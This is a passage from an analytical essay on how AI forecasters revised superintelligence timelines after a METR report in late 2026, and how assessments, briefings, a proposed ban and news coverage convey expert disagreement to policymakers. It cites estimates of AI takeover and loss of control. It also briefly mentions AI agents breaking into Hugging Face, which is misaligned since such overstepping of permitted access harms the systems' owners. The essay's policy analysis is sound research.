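The filtering also makes the forecast depend on a number that METR considered very uncertain. If 80% of METR's figure for all developers came from AI, the same calculation would give about 1.3 instead of 1.7. A result of 1.3 would not have been very surprising, since Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made modelling errors, though they doubted that any would change their main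 conclusions. They couldn't say with confidence why their earlier model had been wrong.

Christiano gave the three Hinton Lectures in Toronto that week. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in the second lecture he argued that AI had produced more mathematics in October than people had in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He thought machine learning was messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but that companies were putting much more effort into automating it.

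Christiano gave his best-known number a few days later, in an interview published on 16 November (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He said there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He separately put the risk of an AI takeover in that year at "more like" 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies go full speed ahead without precautions. These figures are compatible, since superintelligence might arrive without taking over and developers might slow down first. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin 2026), he put the chance of a takeover at something like a coin flip if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. That estimate has no one-year deadline, so it is not his forecast for 2027.

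Geoffrey Hinton, after whom the lectures are named, reacted on 11 November. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Le « parrain » de l'intelligence artificielle met en garde contre un risque* (2026) quotes him as saying that Christiano thought it could happen within 18 months, and that this was terrifying. Hinton planned to tell a group of government leaders about this that Friday.

### How many updates were there?

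By the middle of November, a minister could have heard similar warnings from a team of forecasters, a board member of OpenAI's foundation and a Nobel laureate. Judging by the reasons they gave, their warnings seem to have amounted to roughly two pieces of evidence, although they would have sounded like several experts reaching the same conclusion.

| Who | Earlier view | View in November 2026 | Main new evidence cited |
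|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 50% chance of SAR before 2029 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report |
| Lifland | SAR around 2030 | SAR likely in 2027 | METR's report |
| Christiano | 15% chance of catastrophic loss of control within three years | Takeover within one year nearer 10% than 1% | METR's report and AI's results in mathematics |
| Hinton | 10–20% chance of human extinction within 30 years | No new figure | Christiano's lectures |
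| Häggström | Already shortening his timeline | Transformation plausible within months | Recent events and Christiano's interview |

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that Christiano's words carried considerable weight because Christiano is so respected and qualified. That's a sensible reason for Häggström to change his mind, but a reader who has already listened to Christiano should learn very little more from Häggström's agreement, or from Hinton's.

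Lifland and colleagues published their calculations and Christiano gave his own reasons, so this wasn't a pure information cascade. They were mostly interpreting the same report rather than copying each other, but they are all wrong if the report is wrong.

October's results in mathematics are separate evidence, since they could have alarmed Christiano without METR's findings. HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*, a Japanese report on his interview, says that given both the results and the findings, he would not be surprised by superintelligence in six to 12 months. The argument from mathematics is an analogy, and Christiano himself gave the best reason to doubt it, which is that machine learning needs expensive experiments. Some older public evidence also indicates that AI progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found in April that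 three of four measures showed strong signs of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, but it came too early to confirm what METR found at Anthropic in the autumn.

The individual changes are also easy to exaggerate. If Christiano's 15% risk over three years were spread evenly, it would be about 5% a year, and his estimate for the coming year would have about doubled. But the risk may not have been spread evenly, and "catastrophic loss of control" and "takeover" may not mean quite the same thing.

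Mowshowitz thinks many of the revisions were late. On thezvi, he asks why anyone needed METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying about themselves for months. He had already shortened his own timeline and changed it only slightly in November. He has a point, since Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times about six weeks earlier. But a company preparing to sell shares has an obvious reason to make its progress sound fast, so forecasters were right to give more weight to an independent group that had seen the data.

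### Was the public evidence good enough?

METR made the most direct complaint about the public evidence. It acknowledged that much of the redacted material could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and that the public would have to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Anyone whose view changed a lot was therefore trusting a small team to have interpreted hidden evidence correctly, and Anthropic to have shown that team the right data.

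Forecasters who used only released models could reasonably have found no recent acceleration. Mowshowitz grants on thezvi that the public record could be read as steady progress with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models. In his view, the companies' internal models rule out that reading. The forecaster Peter Wildeford also said that the recent acceleration shows up only when internal models are included. Both men saw this as a reason for alarm. People outside the companies can't test the claim until the companies release the models or more data.

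Ramez Naam compared benchmarks with real research work and found much slower growth on OpenAI's own tasks than the benchmarks implied, which is another reason to wait. Tadepalli, who doubts that automated research would lead to superintelligence, can accept METR's figure of 1.9 and still think the forecasters moved too far.

In the same interview, Patel asked Christiano why revenue growth was slowing if AI progress had doubled. One possible answer is that much of METR's estimate rests on unreleased models, which customers can't buy. If so, revenue should catch up once the companies release them. If it doesn't, that would be a reason to doubt how useful the extra benchmark points are.

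### Who didn't move, and why

Ege Erdil is the clearest example of someone who still disagrees mainly about dates. His forecasts have moved a long way since 2023, but he doesn't expect superintelligence in 2027. He did tell Patel that he expects AI to control robots within about a year, well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. He and Kokotajlo also disagree about how kindly AIs would treat people once AIs greatly outnumber and outthink them, and about whether it matters that today's AIs mostly seem nice. That disagreement could remain even if events settled the one about dates.

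Yann LeCun's disagreement is about methods. He regards language models as a dead end, and in October 2026 he was still predicting gradual progress. METR's report should barely affect this view, because it measured well-specified tasks, many of them in areas such as mathematics and coding where LeCun already accepts that language models are strong. He and Kokotajlo would expect roughly the same results in those areas, so we can't tell from the results which of them is right.

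Some people reject superintelligence for reasons that don't fit either dispute. In Common Dreams, the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein says, "There is no risk superintelligence is coming." She thinks the danger comes from the people who control the technology. That could be true whatever AI can do, so her argument is about which danger deserves attention, not whether superintelligence is possible. The same article quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that superintelligence "is arriving". He was implicitly reacting to the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which nobody had yet verified.

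Doubts about current methods don't always lead experts to expect superintelligence late. Dwarkesh Patel has argued for a year and a half that today's models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less useful at work. Yet his *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) defends his expectation of superintelligence by 2030. These views are consistent if automated researchers can find whatever is missing. LeCun and Patel could therefore agree that current language models have a serious flaw and still disagree about how long it will take to fix. That is a question about AI research, and METR's next report might help to answer it.

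## How official reports and briefings present the disagreement to policymakers

Few ministers have time to read METR's findings or work through a forecaster's model, so they mostly learn what experts think from official assessments, joint statements and conversations with eminent people. Any of these can make experts look more united or more divided than they are.

In late May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and many other researchers signed it. Within two weeks António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that scientists and experts had declared AI an existential threat "on par with the risk of nuclear war". Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, object that he presented the signatories' message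 as the uniform view of experts and glossed over deep divisions. He also made the message stronger, because the signatories had compared priorities rather than probabilities. Someone who thought nuclear war far more likely than extinction by AI could have signed.

### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at Britain's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 to have something better to rely on than joint statements. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and his team published an interim version in May 2024 and full editions in January 2025 and February 2026. Ninety-six experts worked on the 2025 edition, including an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN (Bommasani, 2025, *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*). More than a hundred contributed to the 2026 edition.

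The writers review existing research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. They judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how openly its authors discuss their methods, limitations and opposing views, and they don't require peer review. That's sensible in a field where research moves faster than journals can publish it, but it leaves a lot to the writers' judgement. The advisory panel and outside reviewers comment on drafts, and the writers have the final say over the text.

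Contributors can press their objections while drafts circulate, and the writers describe the disputes that remain. In the interim version, they said that the 75 experts involved still disagreed on several questions, minor and major. But they don't hold a vote, and they don't normally say who holds each view or how many people do. A contributor who thinks they have treated her position unfairly may have to say so elsewhere. Her name on the list shows that she took part, but not necessarily that she agrees with every sentence.

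In the 2026 edition, Bengio's team consider three paths to 2030 plausible. Progress could slow or plateau, perhaps because data or energy runs short. It could continue at its recent pace. Or it could accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They say some economists expect new work to replace the work AI takes over, while others expect lower employment and wages. They also say experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI.

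All of this is fair, but a policymaker couldn't tell from it how many experts hold each view or how much they disagree. "Some experts" could mean 2% of them or 40%. And suppose one expert, Lena, gives a plateau a 5% chance, steady progress 90% and dramatic acceleration 5%, while another, Marco, gives them 30%, 10% and 60%. Both can accept that all three paths are plausible, though Marco thinks acceleration is twelve times as likely as Lena does. A minister deciding whether to prepare for acceleration learns only that she shouldn't rule it out.

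Counting how many contributors hold each view wouldn't help much, because governments nominated many of them and they aren't a representative sample of the field. Survey results would be more useful. Adamczewski's figures for the spread of AI researchers' forecasts, for example, would show a minister that opinion is split and roughly how far apart the two sides are.

Bommasani calls Bengio's report the best synthesis of evidence available for AI policy, but doesn't think its writers should also try to create agreement. Producing the report already takes more than a hundred people many months. They can instead identify agreement that already exists. In the 2025 edition, they reported a high-level consensus that people should judge the danger of openly released AI models by "marginal" risk, meaning the risk a model adds to what is already there. Experts still disagreed about how large that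 added risk is. Telling policymakers that experts agree on what to measure helps them see which research might settle the remaining disagreement.

The report is also slow to include new evidence. The 2026 edition came out five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and nine months before METR reported on Anthropic. Bengio's team began publishing shorter updates between editions in October 2025, which helps. But a minister who read only the main report in November 2026 would have missed the evidence that had just changed forecasters' minds.

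### The United Nations panel

The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. They assess existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, and must give the Assembly a yearly summary that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe any. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States voting against. The members include Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Their first summary was due at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva that July.

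The founding resolution doesn't specify how the panel should treat disputed timelines. Members could fulfil their mandate by publishing a range of forecasts with the reasons behind each, or by leaving dates out. The selection rules favour members from a variety of countries and disciplines, which should help the panel describe how AI affects different parts of the world, but they don't make the 40 members a good sample for estimating how many experts expect superintelligence soon.

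Bommasani wrote his paper before the panel existed. In a footnote he added later, he called its exact function unclear and said that President Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might jeopardize its role. The American vote makes that worry look reasonable. Many of the leading AI companies are American, and without Washington's support the panel may find it harder to see the kind of unpublished results that METR saw at Anthropic. The panel also shares at least one prominent member with the International AI Safety Report, so policymakers shouldn't treat agreement between them as two independent findings.

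### What climate scientists do differently

Many people who want better advice on AI point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the UN established in 1988. Governments and organizations nominate scientists, and a bureau chooses authors from the nominees for expertise and a balance of regions, genders, institutions and disciplines. The authors work in three groups and try to agree by argument instead of voting. After several rounds of outside review, governments go through the summary for policymakers line by line, though the scientists can veto any change that misrepresents the science. Bommasani adds that the authors may describe alternative interpretations where they can't agree, and that they attach dissenting comments from authors and reviewers.

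The IPCC's authors also use a fixed vocabulary that separates confidence from likelihood. To decide how confident they are in a finding, they ask how good the evidence is (limited, medium or robust) and how well it agrees (low, medium or high). They combine the answers into one of five levels, from very low to very high confidence. Likelihood is the probability that something has happened or will happen, and each term has a range:

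| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

How likely an event is and how confident someone is in that estimate are separate questions. A person can be very confident that a fair die is unlikely to land on six. But if she has read only one leaked memo about a new AI model, she may think its release next month is likely and still have low confidence in that estimate, because another memo could change her mind. If a briefing described superintelligence as "about as likely as not by 2040, with low confidence", a minister would know that the estimate could change a lot after one new report. She couldn't learn the probability, or how firm it is, from the word "plausible".

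Even with the IPCC's vocabulary, a reader couldn't tell how many experts dissent, because "low agreement" could mean an even split or a small, stubborn minority. IPCC authors also normally give a likelihood only when their confidence is high. If writers on AI followed that rule, they would seldom give a probability for superintelligence.

In 2007 Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued in *Science* that striving for consensus had led the IPCC to play down extreme possibilities. Their main example was the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica. That year's IPCC report projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. The range left out any future increase in how fast the ice sheets flow into the sea, because the models couldn't represent it and the report's authors saw no agreed basis for estimating it. They explained this in the text and said that faster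 flow might add another 10 to 20 centimetres or possibly more, but the range was easier to remember. The previous report, in 2001, had given an upper figure of 88 centimetres. A policymaker comparing the two could have concluded that the worst case had become milder, when new observations of the glaciers had made scientists less sure of their models.

Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted the IPCC to keep seeking consensus, but also to give badly understood processes as much attention as model results and to use experts' individual judgements to show what the agreed range left out. The IPCC's 2021 report comes much closer to this. For very high emissions, it gives a likely rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100, but says a rise approaching two metres can't be ruled out.

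A consensus report on AI could go wrong in the same way. Its authors might agree that AI will keep improving at coding, fail to agree about an intelligence explosion, and publish a projection that leaves the explosion out. Bommasani concedes this and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

The comparison with climate is limited, however, because climate scientists in 2007 agreed on the basic physics of warming and were unsure about one part of its effects. Most of a superintelligence forecast concerns a process that is poorly understood. A report that omits whether automated research leads to an intelligence explosion therefore omits most of what Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about.

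The IPCC has produced six assessments in 37 years, while the AI Futures Project revised its forecasts five days after METR's report. IPCC authors rely mostly on published research, but the evidence that METR found most informative is secret. Many leading AI experts also work for the companies they would assess. A conflict-of-interest policy like the IPCC's would help, but if it excluded all these experts, the remaining authors would know less about the newest systems.

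Fisher and Severini divide the experts into "transformationalists", who expect AGI to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Each camp has a strong and a weak version. Kurzweil is a strong transformationalist because he treats the outcome as inevitable, while Bostrom is a weak one because he thinks it is likely if technological progress continues and superintelligence is feasible. According to Fisher and Severini, the camps disagree mainly about whether a non-biological intelligence is possible, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and what path technology tends to follow over the long run. Computer scientists have no special authority on the last two questions, so Fisher and Severini want a broader definition of an expert.

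If they are right, a review of the technical literature would summarize evidence that isn't the main reason for either camp's view. They seem partly right, but several forecasters changed their views within days of seeing METR's figures, so technical evidence does matter to people who already take superintelligence seriously. A panel would probably do best to include historians of technology and commission measurements like METR's.

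### Alternatives to a consensus report

RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that governments plan for several futures without settling on a forecast. Defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and the paper recommends a similar approach to AGI. Planners would choose scenarios that are plausible, consequential and badly prepared for, and decide beforehand which events should make them reconsider. If AI could complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own, or if it took over more than half of AI research, anyone assuming a long timeline would have to revise their plans. Some policies could wait for direct evidence, such as responses to job losses, which can begin when the losses start to appear. Safety and security measures should respond to what AI becomes able to do.

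The researchers also explain why policymakers often ignore forecasts. An official who reads that an event has a 20% chance of happening still doesn't know whether anything she does would change that chance. She would learn more from conditional forecasts, such as a forecast of how the timeline would change if governments signed a treaty.

Scenarios can easily exaggerate dissent, because four scenarios side by side look equally well supported even if almost every expert expects the same one. They can also hide dissent if planners drop a scenario that sounds too strange. Planners still need some probabilities, since a minister considering a costly measure such as a long pause needs at least a rough idea of how likely each scenario is. The best remedy is to print the spread of experts' probabilities next to every scenario. Planners would also need to specify how they will measure each trigger,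 since Naam found that benchmarks and companies' own records give very different estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete.

RAND's researchers write that "Structured disagreement matters more than consensus", because decision-makers need to know whether experts differ over facts, theories or values. They also want forecasting institutions to be independent of the organizations they make predictions about. That recommendation is in slight tension with how the report was written, since models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of it. The human researchers directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text, and they disclosed this arrangement at the start.

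A public map of the arguments would show the structure of the disagreement directly. Hahn, Madsen and Reed (2022), in *Managing Expert Disagreement for the Policy Process and Beyond*, distrust the usual practice of asking a few leading experts to summarize a dispute. Even well-meaning experts find it hard to be fair to the other side of a debate they have taken part in, and they may disagree about what counts as evidence. Hahn and her colleagues propose the following steps:

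1. A group of researchers finds the relevant studies and marks the individual arguments in them.
2. They enter the arguments into software that draws a map of which claims support or attack which others.
3. The leading proponents of each view check the map and ask for corrections.
4. A much larger group of researchers says how confident they are in each theory and how strong they find each argument.
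5. Policymakers receive the map together with the results of this poll.

The poll would follow one that the University of Chicago's business school runs among economists, which shows both the overall result and each economist's answer. A map of the superintelligence dispute might have one branch for the claim that AI will automate AI research and another for the claim that automated research leads to superintelligence. If most researchers rated the evidence for the first claim as strong and the evidence for the second as weak, a minister would see at once which claim Tadepalli doubts and how many researchers share that doubt.

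Of the three alternatives, this one is the least likely to hide or exaggerate dissent, because the poll provides numbers that a map or a list of scenarios lacks. The map alone could mislead, since a fringe theory with ten ingenious arguments would take up more room than a popular one with two good ones. The map also couldn't include METR's redacted evidence. However, someone has to choose who takes part in the poll, and safety researchers would give very different results from academics.

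Nobody knows yet how well the idea would work. Hahn and colleagues tested only the map-building, using four papers on whether people understand risks better as frequencies ("40 out of 100") than as probabilities. They lacked the time and staff to map the whole literature. They warn that even a moderately complex text rarely has a single correct structure, so two careful analysts may map it differently, which is a good reason to let the proponents check the map before anyone votes.

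Bommasani would give the job of forming consensus to NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, which drew more than 16,000 people in 2024. He suggests starting with cheap pilots. A standing working group would meet year-round and present its conclusions at the conference. A special track would publish opinion surveys, analyses of conflicting evidence and agreements of the form "if this happens, then do that". The conference would also stage debates on unsettled questions and survey researchers before and after it. Those surveys would record what experts thought beforehand, which most panels and debates on superintelligence have not done.

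He answers the objection that AI researchers are too divided for this to work. He argues that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus only through sustained effort. People who disagree about the risks can also agree on better ways to measure them. But he develops two examples that are narrower than superintelligence: which tests of AI models policymakers should trust, and how to decide which models a law should cover. For instance, an American executive order applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and researchers disagree about whether computing power is a good guide to risk. These questions suit a pilot because technical evidence can do much to settle them. Success with them wouldn't show that the same process could produce agreement about whether to build superintelligence.

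Members of a body set up to form consensus will always be tempted to hide dissent, because they will want something to announce at the end of the conference. The easiest way to get it is to choose mild wording, as at Asilomar in 2017. Publishing the survey results in full would be a reasonable safeguard. Bommasani acknowledges another danger, that the AI industry funds much of NeurIPS and has people among the conference's leaders. He thinks NeurIPS can manage this with its existing methods for handling conflicts of interest in peer review. That may be too hopeful, because companies have far more reason to interfere with a rule that could cost them billions than with a decision about one paper.

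He also warns that running several consensus processes in parallel could fragment opinion. The UN panel has since become one of them. But if a NeurIPS group and the UN panel had different members, used different methods and still reached the same conclusion, their agreement would be much better evidence than either report alone.

### Hinton in Dublin

EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November 2026. They invited two outsiders, Geoffrey Hinton and Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral (Euronews, *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit*, 2026).

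The best account of what Hinton told them comes from two people who were there, the Irish premier, Micheál Martin, and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. LBC's *AI should be for benefit rather than ‘ruination’ of mankind*, a Press Association story, quotes both. Martin said that Hinton had argued strongly for global governance and regulation, called Europe the bastion of AI regulation, and made clear that he was a scientist and not a policy expert. Von der Leyen said that he had set out the "enormous risks" of AI, specifically "runaway AI", and urged Europe to start a system of global governance. The headline of Burne (2026), *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’*, gives his warning as a conditional, that humanity could be "toast" if nobody can control AI.

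Neither leader mentioned a date or a probability in the remarks that LBC carried. Hinton had promised to tell them about Christiano's warning of 18 months, which had alarmed him because he used to say that AI might overtake people within ten years. The public can't tell which figure, if any, he gave the leaders, or whether he told them how many researchers would disagree. His explanation for the disagreement would also have been worth sharing with them. According to Fisher and Severini, Hinton has attributed the difference between AI's optimists and pessimists to mood rather than technical disagreement, and described himself as "mildly depressed".

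Mensch's presence didn't give the leaders the other side of the argument. Boursorama's *A Dublin, les dirigeants de l'UE débattent pour la première fois*, an AFP story, reports that Mistral had stayed out of this year's calls to slow AI development, which it saw as an American tactic to protect a lead. That is a view about the companies' motives, and Mistral has an obvious commercial interest in it. InfoCom's *Η ΕΕ βάζει στο τραπέζι τη χρηματοδότηση ευρωπαϊκών μοντέλων AI* (2026), a Greek report, says that the two guests also took part in different discussions, Mensch in one on competitiveness and Hinton in one on AI's effects on society. Nobody seems to have been invited to argue the position of a sceptic such as LeCun or Tadepalli.

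The leaders responded warmly and in general terms. Martin's takeaway was that AI needs to be designed from the start for the benefit of mankind. Von der Leyen said the discussion had turned to controlling new frontier models, and compared this to requiring drug companies to test a product before people can use it. According to NTV's *Yapay zekanın babasından yeni uyarı. "İnsanlık kontrolünü 3 yılda kaybedebilir* (2026), Hinton has made the same comparison and wants developers to satisfy an independent body before they release an advanced model. The comparison fits the November warnings badly, because a drug is mostly dangerous to the people who take it, whereas an intelligence explosion could happen inside a company before it had released anything.

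António Costa, who chairs the leaders' meetings, said that Europe's experience with its AI Act could help shape international standards. Funding was at least as prominent, with Costa calling for substantial extra money to catch up with foreign competitors and von der Leyen speaking of at least €500 billion of investment for "tech sovereignty", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027. That is a normal interval for the European Council, but it would be about 15% of the remaining time if superintelligence were 18 months away.

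The briefing let Hinton give the leaders news that was only days old, answer their questions, and describe the sort of extreme possibility that Oppenheimer and his colleagues feared a consensus would leave out. But one eminent person can make a contested view sound like the opinion of the whole field, even if he's careful, because his listeners have no one to compare him with. Hinton also gave the leaders a forecast of danger and a policy recommendation in the same talk, which the IPCC's authors try hard to avoid.

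The leaders could fix much of this in February with little effort. They could invite a researcher who disagrees, and ask each expert to write down beforehand what event they are predicting, how likely they think it is, what share of researchers they think would agree, and what evidence would change their mind.

### A ban that only consensus could lift

Assessments and briefings usually only inform a decision, but in October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement that would make a decision depend on scientific consensus. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that governments would not lift until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

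The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether the condition has been met, and the choice of judge would matter a lot. Bengio's team doesn't take votes. Governments appoint the UN panel, and the United States opposed the appointments. A poll at NeurIPS would include many employees of the companies that wanted the ban lifted.

The statement also doesn't say how broad the consensus has to be. So many of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed see a serious risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment that no reasonable threshold would be met today. Better safety research might eventually persuade most of them. But if a regulator required 90% to agree, as the organizers at Asilomar did in 2017, 11% of the researchers could still keep the ban in place indefinitely. People who think the builders should have to prove that superintelligence is safe will see this as the purpose of the condition,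 while people who expect superintelligence to cure diseases will see it as a veto for a small minority. The two groups might also mean different things by "safely". One of FRI's sceptics considered a 1% risk high, while a company might call the same level of risk safe.

Giving a consensus legal force would also change how experts behave, with worse effects than the hidden disagreements that worried Beatty and Moore. Companies would have a strong reason to influence who counts as a scientist, and a researcher who opposed superintelligence on moral grounds would have a reason to say she thought it unsafe. Because of such incentives, people can learn less from a consensus when more depends on it.

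Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump White House on AI, criticized the statement as too vague to turn into policy. He also argued that scientists could reach a consensus on safety only by researching superintelligence, presumably at a government-approved institution, which would then have a dangerous monopoly. Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, answered the general charge of extremism by saying that the proposal isn't a ban in the usual sense. He sees it as requiring adequate safety measures for a technology that its own developers think might cause human extinction.

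Russell's point justifies having some condition, but it leaves open Ball's question about where the evidence would come from. The biologists who paused work on recombinant DNA in 1974 had an easier problem, because they could use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. AI researchers can also test their methods of control on weaker systems, but they disagree about whether a method that works on those would still work on a system that greatly outperforms people. Christiano and Yudkowsky argued about a closely related question in 2021 without settling it.

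A government could make the condition for lifting the ban more specific. It could name the panel, require developers to publish their evidence of safety, poll the panel members privately, and lift the ban only if, say, nine in ten of them put the chance of a catastrophe below a stated figure. That would answer the complaint about vagueness, though governments would still have to agree on the figure and who sits on the panel.

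## How the press reports divided experts, and what readers conclude

The signatories of the 2025 statement also want strong public support before anyone lifts the ban. Most people will learn what scientists think from the news, where a reporter may have to summarise a hundred answers in one sentence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that people respond to their interpretation of AI as much as to what it can do, just as customers can ruin a healthy bank if they believe a rumour about it. If he is right, bad reporting of a sound survey can do harm.

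### A share of votes reported as a probability

In 2025 FRI gave its expert panel, LEAP, three scenarios for what AI will be able to do at the end of 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, and outcompetes any human software engineer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely match this scenario.

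FRI had asked panelists to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened, not to estimate that probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) compares this to an election. Someone who expects Joe Biden to get 55% of the vote doesn't think he has a 55% chance of winning, and may well think he is almost certain to win.

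Under some conditions the two numbers are the same. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a probability p. She expects a share A of the panel to choose "rapid" if progress really is rapid, and a share B to choose it if progress isn't. FRI scores the answers by squared error, so her best answer is the average of the two shares, weighted by how likely each is:

p × A + (1 − p) × B

If all the panelists will recognize rapid progress when they see it, A is 100%, B is 0%, and the best answer is p. But panels make mistakes. In an example adapted from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a panelist gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, so her best answer is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%.

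Readers of the report had the opposite problem, because they knew the answer of 23% and wanted to know the belief behind it. That depends heavily on how much the panelists trusted each other's judgement:

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't rapid | Belief behind an answer of 23% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 10% | 16% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
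| 60% | 0% | 38% |

Most panelists probably didn't do this calculation. The question was three and a half pages long, mostly describing the scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what FRI wanted to know. At least one superforecaster later admitted that he had misread it. Murphy and colleagues seem to have been confused too, since a footnote in their report described yet another question, about the probability that the panel would choose each scenario. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure what the answers mean. That seems right, and panelists who misread the question may even have given exactly the probability that the report claimed they had.

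Bouchard also objected to the scenarios. In the slowest one, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Panelists had no lower option, so they may have treated this as the least that could happen. One of the report's authors replied that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. FRI could measure how much the lack of a lower option affected answers by giving some panelists a less ambitious slow scenario. Bouchard cites an earlier FRI survey in which the answer format made a very large difference. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when people answered in percentages, and 1 in 15 million when they answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the odds of being struck by lightning.

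The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) had a decent reason for asking about the panel. People may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but FRI will be able to count the panel's votes and check who forecast well. Ezra Karger told titotal that the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence, and that this one question didn't affect them much. By 2 December 2025, FRI had corrected both the report and its announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. titotal would have asked for the probability of the scenario directly, as well as asking something FRI could score, which seems the best solution. FRI did ask for timelines for the rapid scenario in its spring 2026 survey.

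The correction didn't reach everyone who had seen the mistake. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* told readers that the experts gave tech leaders' timeline "only a 23% chance of actually happening", and the story still had this wording in April 2026. Gizmodo can't be blamed for calling the number a probability, because FRI had done so first. But it left out that panelists were choosing the best match from only three scenarios, and that the best match needn't be a good one. It also treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing, and said that "most experts in the study" doubted AI would reach superintelligence by 2030. The average can't show what most of them thought, because an average of 23% could come from everyone answering 23%, or from 23% of them answering 100% and the rest answering zero.

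### Almost 40%, or more than half

Two outlets can report the same survey correctly and still leave readers with different impressions. From 1 to 9 October 2026, the technology news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on papers about AI or machine learning. The headline of Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, says that almost 40% want to slow the development of advanced AI. A subheading in Alliancy's French report, *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, says that more than half of the researchers want to ease off. Both reports name Cybernews and give the same dates and sample size, so they are describing the same survey.

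| What should happen to frontier AI development | Share | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 39.2% | 40 |
| Pause temporarily | 15.7% | 16 |
| Keep the current pace | 25.5% | 26 |
| Other answers | 19.6% | 20 |

(The percentages fit 102 answers, so one person apparently skipped the question. Neither outlet breaks down the last fifth, which presumably includes people who want to go faster and people who don't know.)

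Playtech counted only the first row in its headline, and Alliancy added the second. Alliancy's version is more helpful, because a reader who sees "almost 40%" will probably assume that the other 60% are content with the present pace, when only about a quarter chose to keep it. But "more than half" is also uncertain. Even if the 102 people had been a random sample of all AI researchers, the margin of error on 54.9% would be about ten percentage points either way, so the true share could easily be below half. Playtech did warn its readers that the survey doesn't represent a consensus of the scientific community.

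A third outlet, Digital Journal, made the result sound stronger. On 7 November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the researchers in a new survey favoured "slowing or stopping" frontier development. This is very probably the Cybernews survey, since 39.2% and 15.7% add up to 54.9%. If it is, "stopping" is misleading, because the 16 people who made up the 15.7% supported a temporary pause.

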